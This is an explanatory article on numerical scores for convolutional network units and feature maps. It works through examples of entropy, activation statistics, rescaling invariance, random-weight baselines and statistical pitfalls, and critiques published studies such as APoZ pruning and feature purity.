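# Quantitative scores for convolutional units and feature maps: entropy, similarity, statistics and topology

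## Convolutional units, feature maps and what a score can measure

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. The weights are fitted to example data. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, called a feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Further filters process those maps, and the last stage of the network converts the final maps into an output, such as the name of the object in a photograph. These networks became dominant in computer vision after 2012, when one of them, AlexNet, cut the error in the ImageNet image-recognition contest from 26.2% to 15.3% (Thoma, 2017, *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*).

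Training sets the weights automatically, so a person who opens a trained network does not know what a given filter detects, or whether it detects anything. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed many numerical scores meant to determine this without someone inspecting thousands of maps by eye.

Some of them want to understand the network. Others want to prune it by deleting the filters that matter least, so that it runs faster. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Convergence Evaluation for Functional Module*, want to monitor training. Engineers usually train a self-driving car's vision system as a single block and see only its final error, whereas a score on the feature maps could show how far one component's training has progressed. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, use their score to compare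 networks of identical design that perform differently on new images.

### A convolution by hand

In this example, a four-by-four-pixel image shows a bright vertical bar that stops one row above the bottom. Dark pixels are 0 and bright pixels are 1. A three-by-three filter detects edges where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right.

```
image        filter       raw result    negatives set to zero

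0 1 1 0     -1  0  1        3  -3            3  0
0 1 1 0     -1  0  1        2  -2            2  0
0 1 1 0     -1  0  1
0 0 0 0
```

The convolution starts at the top-left three-by-three patch of the image, multiplies each filter weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the nine products. This patch has zeros in its left column and ones in its right column, so the sum is 3. One step to the right, the bright column lies under the weights of -1, so the sum is -3. One row down, the patch includes the dark bottom row, and the two sums become 2 and -2. The filter fits in only four positions, so the resulting map is two by two. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the general rule that an input of width i and a filter of width k yield a map of width i - k + 1. Designers often add a border of zeros around the image to keep the map the same size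 as the image.

Most networks then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting map marks the bar's left edge and is blank at the bar's right edge.

Each number in this final grid is an activation. The whole grid is the feature map, which some papers call an activation map or a channel. A unit is the filter that produced the map, considered across many images rather than one. A layer is a set of units that all receive the same input, typically 32, 64 or 128 of them according to Thoma. Zhao and Zhang instead use "unit" for the map itself.

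A colour photograph enters the network as three grids (red, green and blue), and a deeper layer receives all the maps of the layer before it. In both cases, the filter has a separate slice of weights for each incoming grid, and the layer adds the results together, usually with a constant called a bias. With three-by-three filters, an activation in the first layer depends on nine pixels and one in the second layer depends on 25, so deeper units can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

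The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates how a filter learns its weights. It starts with a filter of two random weights and supplies an image and the edge map that the filter should produce from it. After ten rounds of adjustment, the weights in one run were 1.04 and -0.93, close to the 1 and -1 used to generate the edge map. In an untrained network, every filter still has its random starting weights.

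### Five questions that people put to a unit

The scores differ mainly in what people want to learn from them. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten kinds of farm animal, and one of its units responds to grass.

| Question | What a researcher measures | Result for the grass unit |
|---|---|---|
| How varied are the values in one map? | The spread of activations for a single image | Wide: high over the meadow, lower over a hedge, zero in the sky |
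| How consistently does the unit respond to one class? | Its maps for many images of that class | Active on 92 of 100 cow photographs |
| How much does it repeat other units? | The similarity between its maps and theirs | Nearly identical to a neighbouring unit |
| Does it match a concept that people can name? | The overlap between its active region and a hand-drawn outline | Close match with "grass" |
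| Does the network need it? | Accuracy after switching the unit off | 91% before, 91% after |

Someone looking for a recognisable concept would rightly count this unit among the best in the network, even though someone pruning the network would rightly delete it. Removing the unit doesn't change accuracy because its neighbour supplies the same information, but switching off both might lower accuracy to 84%. The unit's consistent response to cows also may not be specific to cows, since it could be just as active on sheep, which stand on grass too.

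Conversely, a network can rely on a unit that responds to something people have no word for. Zhao and Zhang object that scores based on human concepts cannot rate a unit whose function people don't recognise. A network can also spread one feature over several units (superposition), in which case a score for any single unit captures only part of the feature.

Pruning a network by deleting its low-scoring units can be a weak test of which score is best, because retraining can repair much of the damage. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, used several scores to prune the last block of an image classifier (a transformer rather than a convolutional network) and then retrained it briefly. Every version, including the one pruned at random, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy.

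Scores also differ in how much they cover, so two with similar names can describe quite different things. Some describe a single map, and so a single image. Others can be computed only from a unit's maps for a hundred images. A layer's score may be just the average over its units.

### Shannon entropy

Several of the scores rest on one formula, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, their entropy is

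H = -(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ... + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero only when one outcome is certain, reaches its maximum of log n when all n outcomes are equally likely, and rises whenever the probabilities become more equal.

The small feature map above contains the values 3, 0, 2 and 0. A position chosen at random has the value 0 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, each of these three terms contributes 0.5, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. With natural logarithms, it is 1.04 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so an entropy printed without its unit is ambiguous by that factor. Dividing by the maximum, here log 3, gives a normalised entropy of 0.95 in either unit.

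Whether a high entropy is desirable depends on which distribution it is computed from. A blank map has an entropy of zero, so a researcher who computes the entropy of the values inside one map may reasonably treat a high result as a sign of content. Zhao and Zhang instead reduce each map to one whole number that describes its spatial pattern, collect that number over many images of one class, and compute the entropy of the collection, which they call feature entropy. Low feature entropy is better, because a unit that has learned what the images share should give nearly the same number each time. They write at one point in their introduction that high feature entropy marks an effective unit, but their method and results all treat low values as better. Feature purity, a score for a whole layer, uses a third distribution, how often each channel is active across a set of images.

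### Rescaling

Doubling every weight in the edge filter changes the map to 6, 0, 4, 0. If the weights that the next layer applies to that map are then halved, the two changes cancel and the network gives the same output for every image. The same is true when the filter's weights are multiplied by any positive factor c and the next layer's are divided by c, because max(0, cx) = c·max(0, x), where max(0, x) sets negatives to zero. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) formally described this rescaling for a single unit in *Path-SGD*, and Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that it also holds for convolutional layers.

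A score meant to describe what a unit does should therefore be the same before and after. In the example, the mean activation rises from 1.25 to 2.5, while the share of zeros stays at one half. Whether the entropy changes depends on how the activations are sorted into bins. If the bins stretch with the values, the entropy stays at 1.5 bits. If the bins have a fixed width of 4, the original values all fall into the first bin and the entropy is 0, while the doubled values split evenly between the first two bins and the entropy is 1 bit.

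Dinh and colleagues used rescaling to undermine flatness, a popular score for whole networks. A network is flat if its error changes little when its weights change slightly, or sharp if it changes a lot, and many researchers held that flatter networks cope better with new data. Rescaling could make the same network look arbitrarily sharp without changing its behaviour on new data.

The problem is just as serious for single units. Asiaee tested a pruning method that keeps the units whose activations vary most. Multiplying a unit's activations by s multiplies their variance by s², so using a different factor for each unit can rank the units in any order. With factors between 0.01 and 100, the sets of units kept in functionally identical networks had an overlap of 0.35 (shared units divided by all units in either set), compared with about a third for random choice. Asiaee fixed this by multiplying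 each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights, which the same rescaling divides by s². The kept sets then matched exactly.

Many convolutional networks include batch normalisation, a step that brings each channel's values to a standard mean and spread. This only partly protects activation measurements from rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that one can scale the layer before such a step without compensating elsewhere, because the step cancels the change. Activations measured after the step are therefore unaffected by that rescaling. But batch normalisation normally ends with an adjustable multiplier, and one can rescale that multiplier and compensate in the next layer's weights, as before.

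### The untrained-network baseline

Passing the rescaling check is only weak evidence that a score is useful, since a score that gave every unit the same value would also pass. A useful score should also distinguish a trained network from an untrained one with the same architecture.

This is harder than it sounds, because a random filter still passes on much of the structure of the image. Here is one with arbitrary weights:

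```
 0.4  -0.2   0.7
 0.1   0.5  -0.3
-0.6   0.8   0.2
```

The random filter gives the map 1.7, 1.0, 0.7, 0.8 when applied to the image of the bar. All four values differ, so if each distinct value counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is 2 bits. This is the maximum for four positions and is higher than the edge filter's entropy. Anyone who took varied activations as a sign of learning would therefore prefer the random filter.

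Zhao and Zhang ran the comparison on VGG16, a standard image classifier, with one trained unit and 100 random ones. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute activations, was 29.5 for the trained unit and averaged 32.2 for the random units, with a standard deviation of 30.9, so a random unit could easily outscore the trained one. The L1 norm also fails the rescaling check, because halving the filters reduced it to 14.6 while accuracy stayed at 83%. The average percentage of zeros shows why a score needs both checks. It stayed at 17.14% when the filters were halved, but it varied so widely among random units that Zhao and Zhang judged it useless for telling them from the trained one.

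Comparing against random weights draws heavily on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a study of images that highlight the pixels behind a network's decision. It randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time, and compared the resulting images with the originals. If a method's images barely change when the weights do, they cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

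Newer methods have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied automatic scores to features extracted from language models and got apparently meaningful results from models with random weights. It concludes that trained models may well contain more than random ones, but that a good average score does not establish this. The underlying difficulty is distinguishing what a network computes from structure already present in its data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, lists this as an open problem.

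The result of the baseline comparison can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on purpose-built tasks, in which each picture held several objects and only one determined the label. Two common highlighting methods both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. For unit scores, the trained and untrained networks should at least be given the same images, and the gap between them should appear on more than one dataset.

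## Simple activation statistics and layer-by-layer significance tests

The cheapest scores use only the activations themselves. Suppose a unit gives this feature map for one image:

```
0  0  4
0  2  6
0  0  0
```

The last column of the table shows the values after a rescaling that halves the unit's activations.

| Statistic | Formula for a map with M activations | Value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
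| Mean activation | Sum of the activations, divided by M | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| L1 norm | Sum of the absolute activations | 12 | 6 |
| Share of zeros | Number of zeros, divided by M | 67% | 67% |

Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive constant changes their mean and L1 norm but not the share of zeros. The L1 norm also depends on the size of the map. After ReLU, it equals the mean times the number of positions, so it ranks units within a layer exactly as the mean does but is misleading across layers. Maps in VGG16's first layer have 224 × 224 positions and those in its last convolutional layer have 14 × 14, so for the same mean activation, the first-layer map has an L1 norm 256 times as large.

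Rescaling doesn't change the number of dead maps in a layer if "dead" means that every activation is exactly zero, but it can if "dead" means that no activation exceeds some positive cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, the map above is alive before the rescaling and dead after it.

Pruning papers often use "L1 norm" to mean the sum of the absolute weights in a filter, which can be computed without images. Rescaling changes this sum too. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) compared pruning by this sum with pruning by activation statistics on a VGG16 trained on small photographs. Removing the filters with the smallest sums worked better than removing those whose feature maps had the lowest mean activation or L1 norm. Pruning by the standard deviation of the activations worked as well as pruning by the weight sum, or better, until about 60% of the maps were gone.

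### Whether quiet units matter

The argument for these statistics, as *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) puts it, is that a unit that rarely activates for any image can do little to help the network tell images apart. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, turned this into a score called APoZ (average percentage of zeros). For N images,

APoZ = (zeros in all N maps) / (N × M).

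If the unit above gives a blank map for a second image, 15 of its 18 activations are zero and its APoZ is 83%.

Hu and colleagues measured APoZ in VGG16 on 50,000 ImageNet images. It averaged 31% in the second convolutional layer and 93% in the last. They then removed the units with the highest APoZ from two late layers and retrained the network. After six rounds of this, the parameter count had fallen by a factor of 2.59 and accuracy had risen from 68.36% to 70.44%.

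That is weaker evidence for APoZ than it looks, because the original network, at 68.36%, did not get the extra training. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) reports that longer training alone raised an unpruned VGG16 from 72.2% to 75% on bird species. The accuracy after trimming but before retraining is more informative. It fell to 64.09% in the first round, so the removed units were contributing to accuracy.

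A high APoZ can also be a sign of specialisation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a unit that activated for only one of them would have an APoZ of at least 99.9% on a balanced set of images. APoZ does not distinguish such a unit from a nearly useless one.

Molchanov and colleagues tested the statistics more directly. They removed each map in turn and ranked the maps by how much the network's error changed. They then calculated how well each simple statistic reproduced this ranking within a layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than random.

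| Network and images | Mean activation | Standard deviation | APoZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG16, birds | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| VGG16, flowers | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.19 | -0.06 |

The first four networks were trained on ImageNet and then adapted to a narrower task. A plausible explanation, not tested here, is that the narrower task leaves many units with nothing to respond to, so quiet units really are dispensable. On ImageNet itself, the statistics were almost useless.

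Scale also matters when comparing units across layers. For VGG16 on birds, the agreement for mean activation was only 0.35 over all layers together, but it rose to 0.64 when Molchanov and colleagues divided each unit's score by the overall size of the scores in its layer.

### Feature maps from skin and lung images

In *Using feature maps to unpack the CNN 'Black box' theory* (2023), Azam, Montaha and colleagues applied simple statistics to whole layers. They examined the maps from three convolutional layers on two medical datasets, close-up photographs of skin lesions (dermoscopy) and CT scans of lungs. They described each map with 17 geometrical features (shape) and six intensity features (brightness).

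They then tested whether the layers differed. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which is roughly how much that difference would vary by chance. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares three or more groups and gives an F-value, the variation between the groups relative to the variation within them. In both datasets, most of the geometrical and intensity features differed significantly between layers.

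Dead maps made up 20–60% of the maps for dermoscopy and 2–20% for CT. Azam and colleagues also used seven standard measures to compare the maps with each other and with the input image.

| Measure | What it compares | Dermoscopy | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average squared difference between matching pixels | 1,860–31,399 | 171–6,089 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square root of the MSE | 0.81–1 | 0.21–1 |
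| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | MSE on a reversed logarithmic scale | 3–15 | 10–25 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Local brightness, contrast and pattern; 1 means identical | 0.01–0.84 | 0.3–0.81 |
| Universal quality index (UQI) | An older relative of SSIM | 0.02–0.86 | 0.01–0.88 |
| Dice score (DSC) | Overlap of two regions; 1 means complete | 0.37–0.53 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Spectral angle (SAM) | Angle between two images treated as vectors; 0 means the same pattern | 0.12–1.53 | 0.19–1.55 |

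They concluded that the maps differ greatly from one another and from the input. But the seven measures are not all independent. For 8-bit images, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE), and applying this formula to the ends of the dermoscopy MSE range gives 15.4 and 3.2, the ends of the reported PSNR range. The RMSE values must be on a different scale, since the square roots of the dermoscopy MSEs range from 43 to 177.

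Dead maps could also explain some of the difference between the datasets. The MSE between a blank map and the input is the input's average squared brightness. For a skin photograph with a uniform brightness of 177 out of 255, that would be 31,329, almost exactly the top of the dermoscopy range. A mostly dark CT slice would give a much lower MSE.

Azam and colleagues ran the model three times and found notable variation between runs in the mean, median, maximum and minimum of most geometrical features. They also used F-values to see in which layers the maps differed most between image classes. The highest average F-value was in layer 1 for dermoscopy and layer 3 for CT, both in the third run. Because the results varied so much, three runs are too few to establish that the layer with the highest average differs between the two datasets.

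### What can go wrong with the tests

Suppose two layers have 100 units each, and a researcher records their maps for 100 images. That makes 10,000 maps per layer. Suppose also that average brightness differs between the layers by 0.05 standard deviations, so little that a random map from the brighter layer beats a random map from the other only 51% of the time. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the relation between t and the standardised difference d, which rearranges to

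t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of maps. Here t is about 3.5, and the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the layers were really the same) is about 0.0004. With 100 maps per layer, the same difference would give a t of 0.35. A significant result therefore needs its effect size beside it.

The p-value of 0.0004 is also wrong, because the formula assumes 10,000 independent maps. Maps resemble each other when they show the same lesion in the same image or come from the same unit and therefore the same filter. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating them as 20 independent data points gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while averaging each rat's measurements first gives 0.287.

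The same correction applies to the layers. With 100 maps per unit, if 30% of the variation in brightness lies between units rather than within them, the usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.30 = 30.7. The 10,000 maps then count as about 326 independent ones, and t falls from 3.5 to 0.64. Adding images would barely raise the effective sample size. If the claim is about training in general, the independent samples are the training runs, of which Azam and colleagues had three.

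Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Testing 23 features on each of the three pairs of layers takes 69 t-tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would be significant even if the layers didn't differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0007.

Layers also differ by design. If one layer's maps are 64 positions wide and the next layer's are 32, a bright patch that covers 400 positions in the first covers about 100 in the second. A t-test on area would easily detect this difference. Measuring area as a share of the map removes this particular artefact.

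### What an untrained network would add

Even a large, properly tested difference between layers doesn't show that either has learned anything. Two layers of random filters also produce different maps, because the second receives the first's output instead of the image.

Untrained networks can have dead maps too. On an evenly bright patch, a filter's output before ReLU is the brightness times the sum of its weights, plus the bias. If a random filter's weights sum to a negative number and its bias is zero, ReLU sets the output to zero across the patch. A smooth, bright skin photograph could therefore produce many dead maps before training, while the sharp edges in a CT slice might keep the same filters active somewhere.

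*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a suitable test. It takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis, without a correction for multiple tests, found responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The researcher computes the same statistic on the trained network and on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

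With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. For the medical images, the statistic could be the difference in brightness between layers 1 and 2. Every random network has the same map sizes, receives the same images and goes through the same analysis, so these factors affect both sides of the comparison.

Comparing a trained model with randomised copies can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies.

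Shuffling the data is a poor substitute for comparing against random networks. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found that every smooth pattern it examined easily passed a shuffling test, because shuffling destroys smoothness. Feature maps are usually smooth too. Instead of shuffling, the study required a trained network to exceed the 95th percentile of a comparison group that included untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

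A study of number sense used ANOVA to look for positions in a trained network's feature maps that responded to the number of dots in an image, regardless of the dots' size or arrangement, and found that 9.6% of positions did. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same test on an untrained network and got 12.8%. In both networks the share shrank towards zero as they added images, so they attributed the original result to too small a sample.

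Their explanation is doubtful because the test required a p-value below 0.01 for number, so chance alone should have let through at most about 1% of positions. The test also required that the dots' appearance have no significant effect, and with more images even tiny effects become significant and disqualify a position. The result from the untrained network still shows that the original count was not evidence of learning.

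Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found a similar pattern in AlexNet, where 7.7% of responses were number-selective before training and 5.7% after. But the selective responses were much sharper after training, with an average selectivity of 0.948 compared with 0.569 before, which a count alone would not show.

A stricter test can better separate trained networks from untrained ones. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units that preferred faces, bodies or scenes to every other category with a t above 7, and then checked them on new images. Trained networks had such units, but none of 20 untrained networks did. With a threshold of 3, some units in untrained networks passed, but their preferences did not consistently hold on the new images.

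### Statistics of class separation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis*, proposed two measures of how well units separate one object class from the rest. They took the largest activation in each unit's map within the region containing an object.

The Gaussian confusion measure describes a single unit by fitting one bell curve to its responses to a class and another to its responses to everything else, then putting a threshold halfway between the two averages. The decision error Q is the share of the class's curve below the threshold plus the share of the other curve above it. Suppose a unit's average response is 8 for cars and 4 for other objects, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. The threshold is 6, each share is 16%, and Q is 0.32. If the averages were equal, Q would be 1.

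The procedure picks the class with the lowest Q for each unit and computes

GCM = (Q / average Q in the layer) / (m / average m in the layer),

where m is the unit's average response to that class. Low values are good. If the layer averages are 0.8 for Q and 5 for m, the car unit scores 0.25.

Rescaling a unit's activations does not change Q, because the averages, standard deviations and threshold all change by the same factor. Q alone would be a safer score than the full measure, which does change. For example, doubling the car unit's activations doubles m but barely changes the average of a 256-unit layer, so the full measure falls to about 0.13 even though the unit separates cars no better than before.

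The cluster purity measure scores a group of units. Each object is a point whose coordinates are the units' responses to it, and the reference point is set at each unit's highest response. The score is the share of the 200 objects nearest the reference point that belong to a given class. In CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, a unit that responded to the rear of cars scored 0.54 alone. Adding a unit for car windows raised the score to 0.86, and a further unit for the front of cars raised it to 0.90. Rescaling the units' activations can change a group's score, because units with larger activations affect the distances more. The score should also be compared with a baseline for each class, since a group that responded at random would still score higher on a common class than on a rare one.

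A unit can separate classes well without detecting the object itself. Three units that together scored 0.61 for aeroplanes responded to blue or grey backgrounds. The best units for dining tables responded to dishes, cups and elliptical outlines. Xu and colleagues also found a unit that they would not have identified from its mean activation. It responded to vertical lines about equally in all 20 classes, and its output had almost no weight in the next layer.

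They used cluster purity to compare CaffeNet with a larger network, VGG_M_1024, taking the best five units for each class. The larger network scored higher on 18 of 20 classes, which they attributed to its depth. But its last convolutional layer has 512 units, compared with 256 in CaffeNet, and the best five of 512 will tend to score higher than the best five of 256 even if the units are no better on average. They counted 46 of the 512 units (9%) that singled out one class, compared with 28 of 256 (11%) in CaffeNet.

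## Entropy of activation values and of channel use

Each of the simple statistics above summarises one aspect of a map, such as its average or its share of zeros. Entropy summarises a whole distribution, which has to be chosen first. The distribution can be over the values inside one map, the channels that respond across a set of images, or the images that can still be distinguished from a layer's output.

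### Values within one map

Computing a histogram entropy means choosing a range of values, dividing it into bins of equal width, counting the activations in each bin, and applying Shannon's formula to the shares. The nine-position map from the previous section has six activations of 0 and one each of 2, 4 and 6. Its entropy depends heavily on the range and the bins.

| Range | Number of bins | Activations in each bin | Entropy |
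|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 2 | 7, 2 | 0.76 bits |
| 0 to 6 | 3 | 6, 1, 2 | 1.22 bits |
| 0 to 6 | 6 | 6, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1.45 bits |
| 0 to 60 | 3 | 9, 0, 0 | 0 bits |

The last row could arise if a researcher used one range for a whole layer and another unit's activations reached 60. Fitting the range to each map avoids this and keeps rescaling from changing the score. But it magnifies noise, since a map with activations between 0 and 0.001 gets as many bins as one with activations between 0 and 10.

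The entropy is at most 5 bits with 32 bins and 8 bits with 256. The size of the map also limits it. A 7 × 7 map has 49 activations, which can occupy at most 49 bins, so its entropy cannot exceed about 5.6 bits even with 256 bins. With bins this fine, a deeper layer can score lower just because its maps are smaller.

Histogram entropy also doesn't depend on where the activations are:

```
checkerboard     half-filled

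1 0 1 0          1 1 0 0
0 1 0 1          1 1 0 0
1 0 1 0          1 1 0 0
0 1 0 1          1 1 0 0
```

Each map contains eight zeros and eight ones, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. A map that outlines a bird would score the same as random speckle with the same values. Zhao and Zhang's feature entropy differs because it starts from each map's spatial pattern.

*An Information-theoretic Visual Analysis Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen and Shen, 2020) includes histogram entropy in CNNSlicer, a program for exploring the inside of a network. The program scales a map's values to between -1 and 1, sorts them into bins (32, for example), and can average the entropy over a unit's maps for one class of images. Shen and Shen suggest using this to evaluate filters, including dead ones. A blank map has zero entropy, but counting zeros would identify it equally well.

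CNNSlicer also computes a between-sample entropy, meant to measure how varied a set of images or maps is. Each image becomes a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. For points i and j, the program computes a weight, exp(-d/sᵢ), where d is the distance between them and sᵢ adjusts to how crowded the area around i is. To save time, it does this only for each point's nearest neighbours. It then makes the weights symmetric, scales them to add up to 1 and computes their entropy.

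Shen and Shen drew four samples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained a network on each. The entropy was 19.90 bits with 100 images per digit, 22.96 with 500, 24.09 with 1,000 and 25.16 with 2,000. On the smallest sample, the training error took more than 150 epochs (passes through the data) to level off, compared with about 50 on the largest. They concluded that training converges faster on more diverse data.

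The experiment doesn't separate diversity from size. With a fixed number of neighbours per point, doubling the number of images doubles the number of pairs, which adds 1 bit even if the new images are no more varied than the old ones. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 images per digit added 1.07 bits. An epoch also covers 20 times as many images on the largest sample as on the smallest, so 50 epochs on the largest cover a million images, while 150 on the smallest cover 150,000. Measured by images processed, training may well have converged more slowly on the largest sample.

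Meni, Mahendrakar and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a PEEK into YOLOv5 for Satellite Component Recognition*, looked across channels instead. Their method, PEEK, draws a heat map over an image to help explain the decisions of a network that detects satellite parts. It shifts the values in each map to remove negatives. Then, at each position, it adds up x ln x over all channels, where x is the shifted activation. (The printed formula has two minus signs, which cancel.)

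This sum isn't a Shannon entropy, because the activations at a position don't add up to 1, and it can rank positions in the opposite order from entropy. With two channels, activations of 10 and 0 give 23.0, while 5 and 5 give 16.1. If each activation is converted to its share of the total, the first pair has an entropy of 0 and the second has the maximum of 1 bit. A bright spot on a PEEK map is therefore better read as a sign of large activations than of high entropy.

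Histogram entropy can still be informative. In *Modeling Information Flow Through Deep Neural Networks*, Chaddad, Pedersoli and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They computed the entropy of each of the first three layers from a 256-bin histogram of its activations, then gave the three values to a separate classifier. That classifier reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person) of about 94%, 12% higher than the AUC of the network's own output. When they shuffled the diagnoses, the entropies no longer helped.

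The shuffling test shows that the entropies differed between the two groups by more than chance, but not that the difference depended on training. Alzheimer's shrinks the surface of the brain and enlarges the spaces around it, which changes the scan's histogram, so untrained filters might also produce informative entropies.

### How evenly a layer uses its channels

Chen, Cong and Huang (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network Image Feature Measurement Based on Information Entropy*, proposed feature purity, which scores a layer by how evenly its channels respond across a set of images. The calculation goes as follows:

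1. Run an image through the network and note the score of the class it predicts.
2. For each channel, find how much that score would change with a small increase in each activation (the gradient). The average gradient over the map is the channel's weight.
3. Multiply the map by this weight and average the result over all positions.
4. Count the channel as active for this image if the average exceeds 0.5.
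5. Repeat for all images. Divide each channel's count by the total for the layer to get p₁, ..., p_C, where C is the number of channels.

The score is then

purity = -(p₁ log₂ p₁ + ... + p_C log₂ p_C) / log₂ C.

If a layer has four channels with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, each share is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. Dividing by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives a purity of 1. If the counts are 17, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.85 bits, and the purity is about 0.42.

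Chen and colleagues interpret high purity as a fine division of labour, in which different channels respond to different classes. But the formula contains only the totals, not which images produced them. Here are some ways that four channels could respond to 20 animal photographs:

| Photographs | Behaviour of the channels | Counts | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each of cows, sheep, pigs and goats | Each responds to one kind of animal | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
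| The same | Each responds to five random photographs | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| The same | All respond to every photograph | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1 |
| 17 cows, 1 sheep, 1 pig, 1 goat | Each responds to one kind of animal | 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.42 |

A perfectly specialised layer and a completely unspecialised one both get the top score. The specialised layer loses its high score if some classes have more photographs than others, so Chen and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of images per class. Telling the first three rows apart requires a measure that compares a unit's responses between classes, such as the class selectivity index.

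The gradient weights keep purity the same when a unit's activations are rescaled and the next layer compensates. If the activations double and the next layer's weights halve, the gradient also halves, so the product in step 3 doesn't change. However, multiplying all the final class scores by 3 triples every product without changing any prediction, so more channels can pass the fixed threshold. The published formulas have no step that puts different networks or layers on a common scale.

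Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 for the threshold on two networks. They chose 0.5 because it separated the layers clearly, whereas higher values sharply reduced purity, especially in the early layers. They then compared the last convolutional layers of five ImageNet classifiers.

| Network | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.43% | 0.512 |
| VGG16 | 71.64% | 0.793 |
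| DenseNet121 | 74.67% | 0.870 |
| ResNet50 | 76.00% | 0.948 |
| SENet154 | 81.30% | 0.963 |

The two columns rank the five networks in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But five is a small sample, and another result in the same paper breaks the pattern. VGG16 with batch normalisation had a purity of 0.934 in its last layer, well above DenseNet121, although it is slightly less accurate, at about 73%.

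Purity also favours layers with more channels. If half the channels in a layer never respond and the others respond equally often, purity is 0.875 with 256 channels, as in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and 0.909 with 2,048, as in ResNet50's. This difference explains little of AlexNet's low score.

Purity does not rise steadily through a network either. In ResNet50, it fell from 0.692 to 0.641, 0.491 and 0.337 over four successive stages, then rose to 0.948 in the last stage. Average purity over five layers also fell slightly from VGG13 to VGG16 to VGG19, even though the purity of the last layer rose.

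A second experiment followed two networks during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epochs | Tiny VGG accuracy | Tiny VGG purity | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.25% | 0.713 | 87.50% | 0.810 |
| 20 | 81.25% | 0.756 | 87.50% | 0.826 |
| 50 | 85.50% | 0.823 | 93.75% | 0.887 |
| 100 | 87.50% | 0.835 | 95.50% | 0.946 |

Purity rose at every step. Six of the eight accuracies are exact multiples of 1/16, which is unlikely for a test set of 10,000 images and suggests that they may come from a much smaller batch. The table starts at epoch 10, so it doesn't show the purity of an untrained network.

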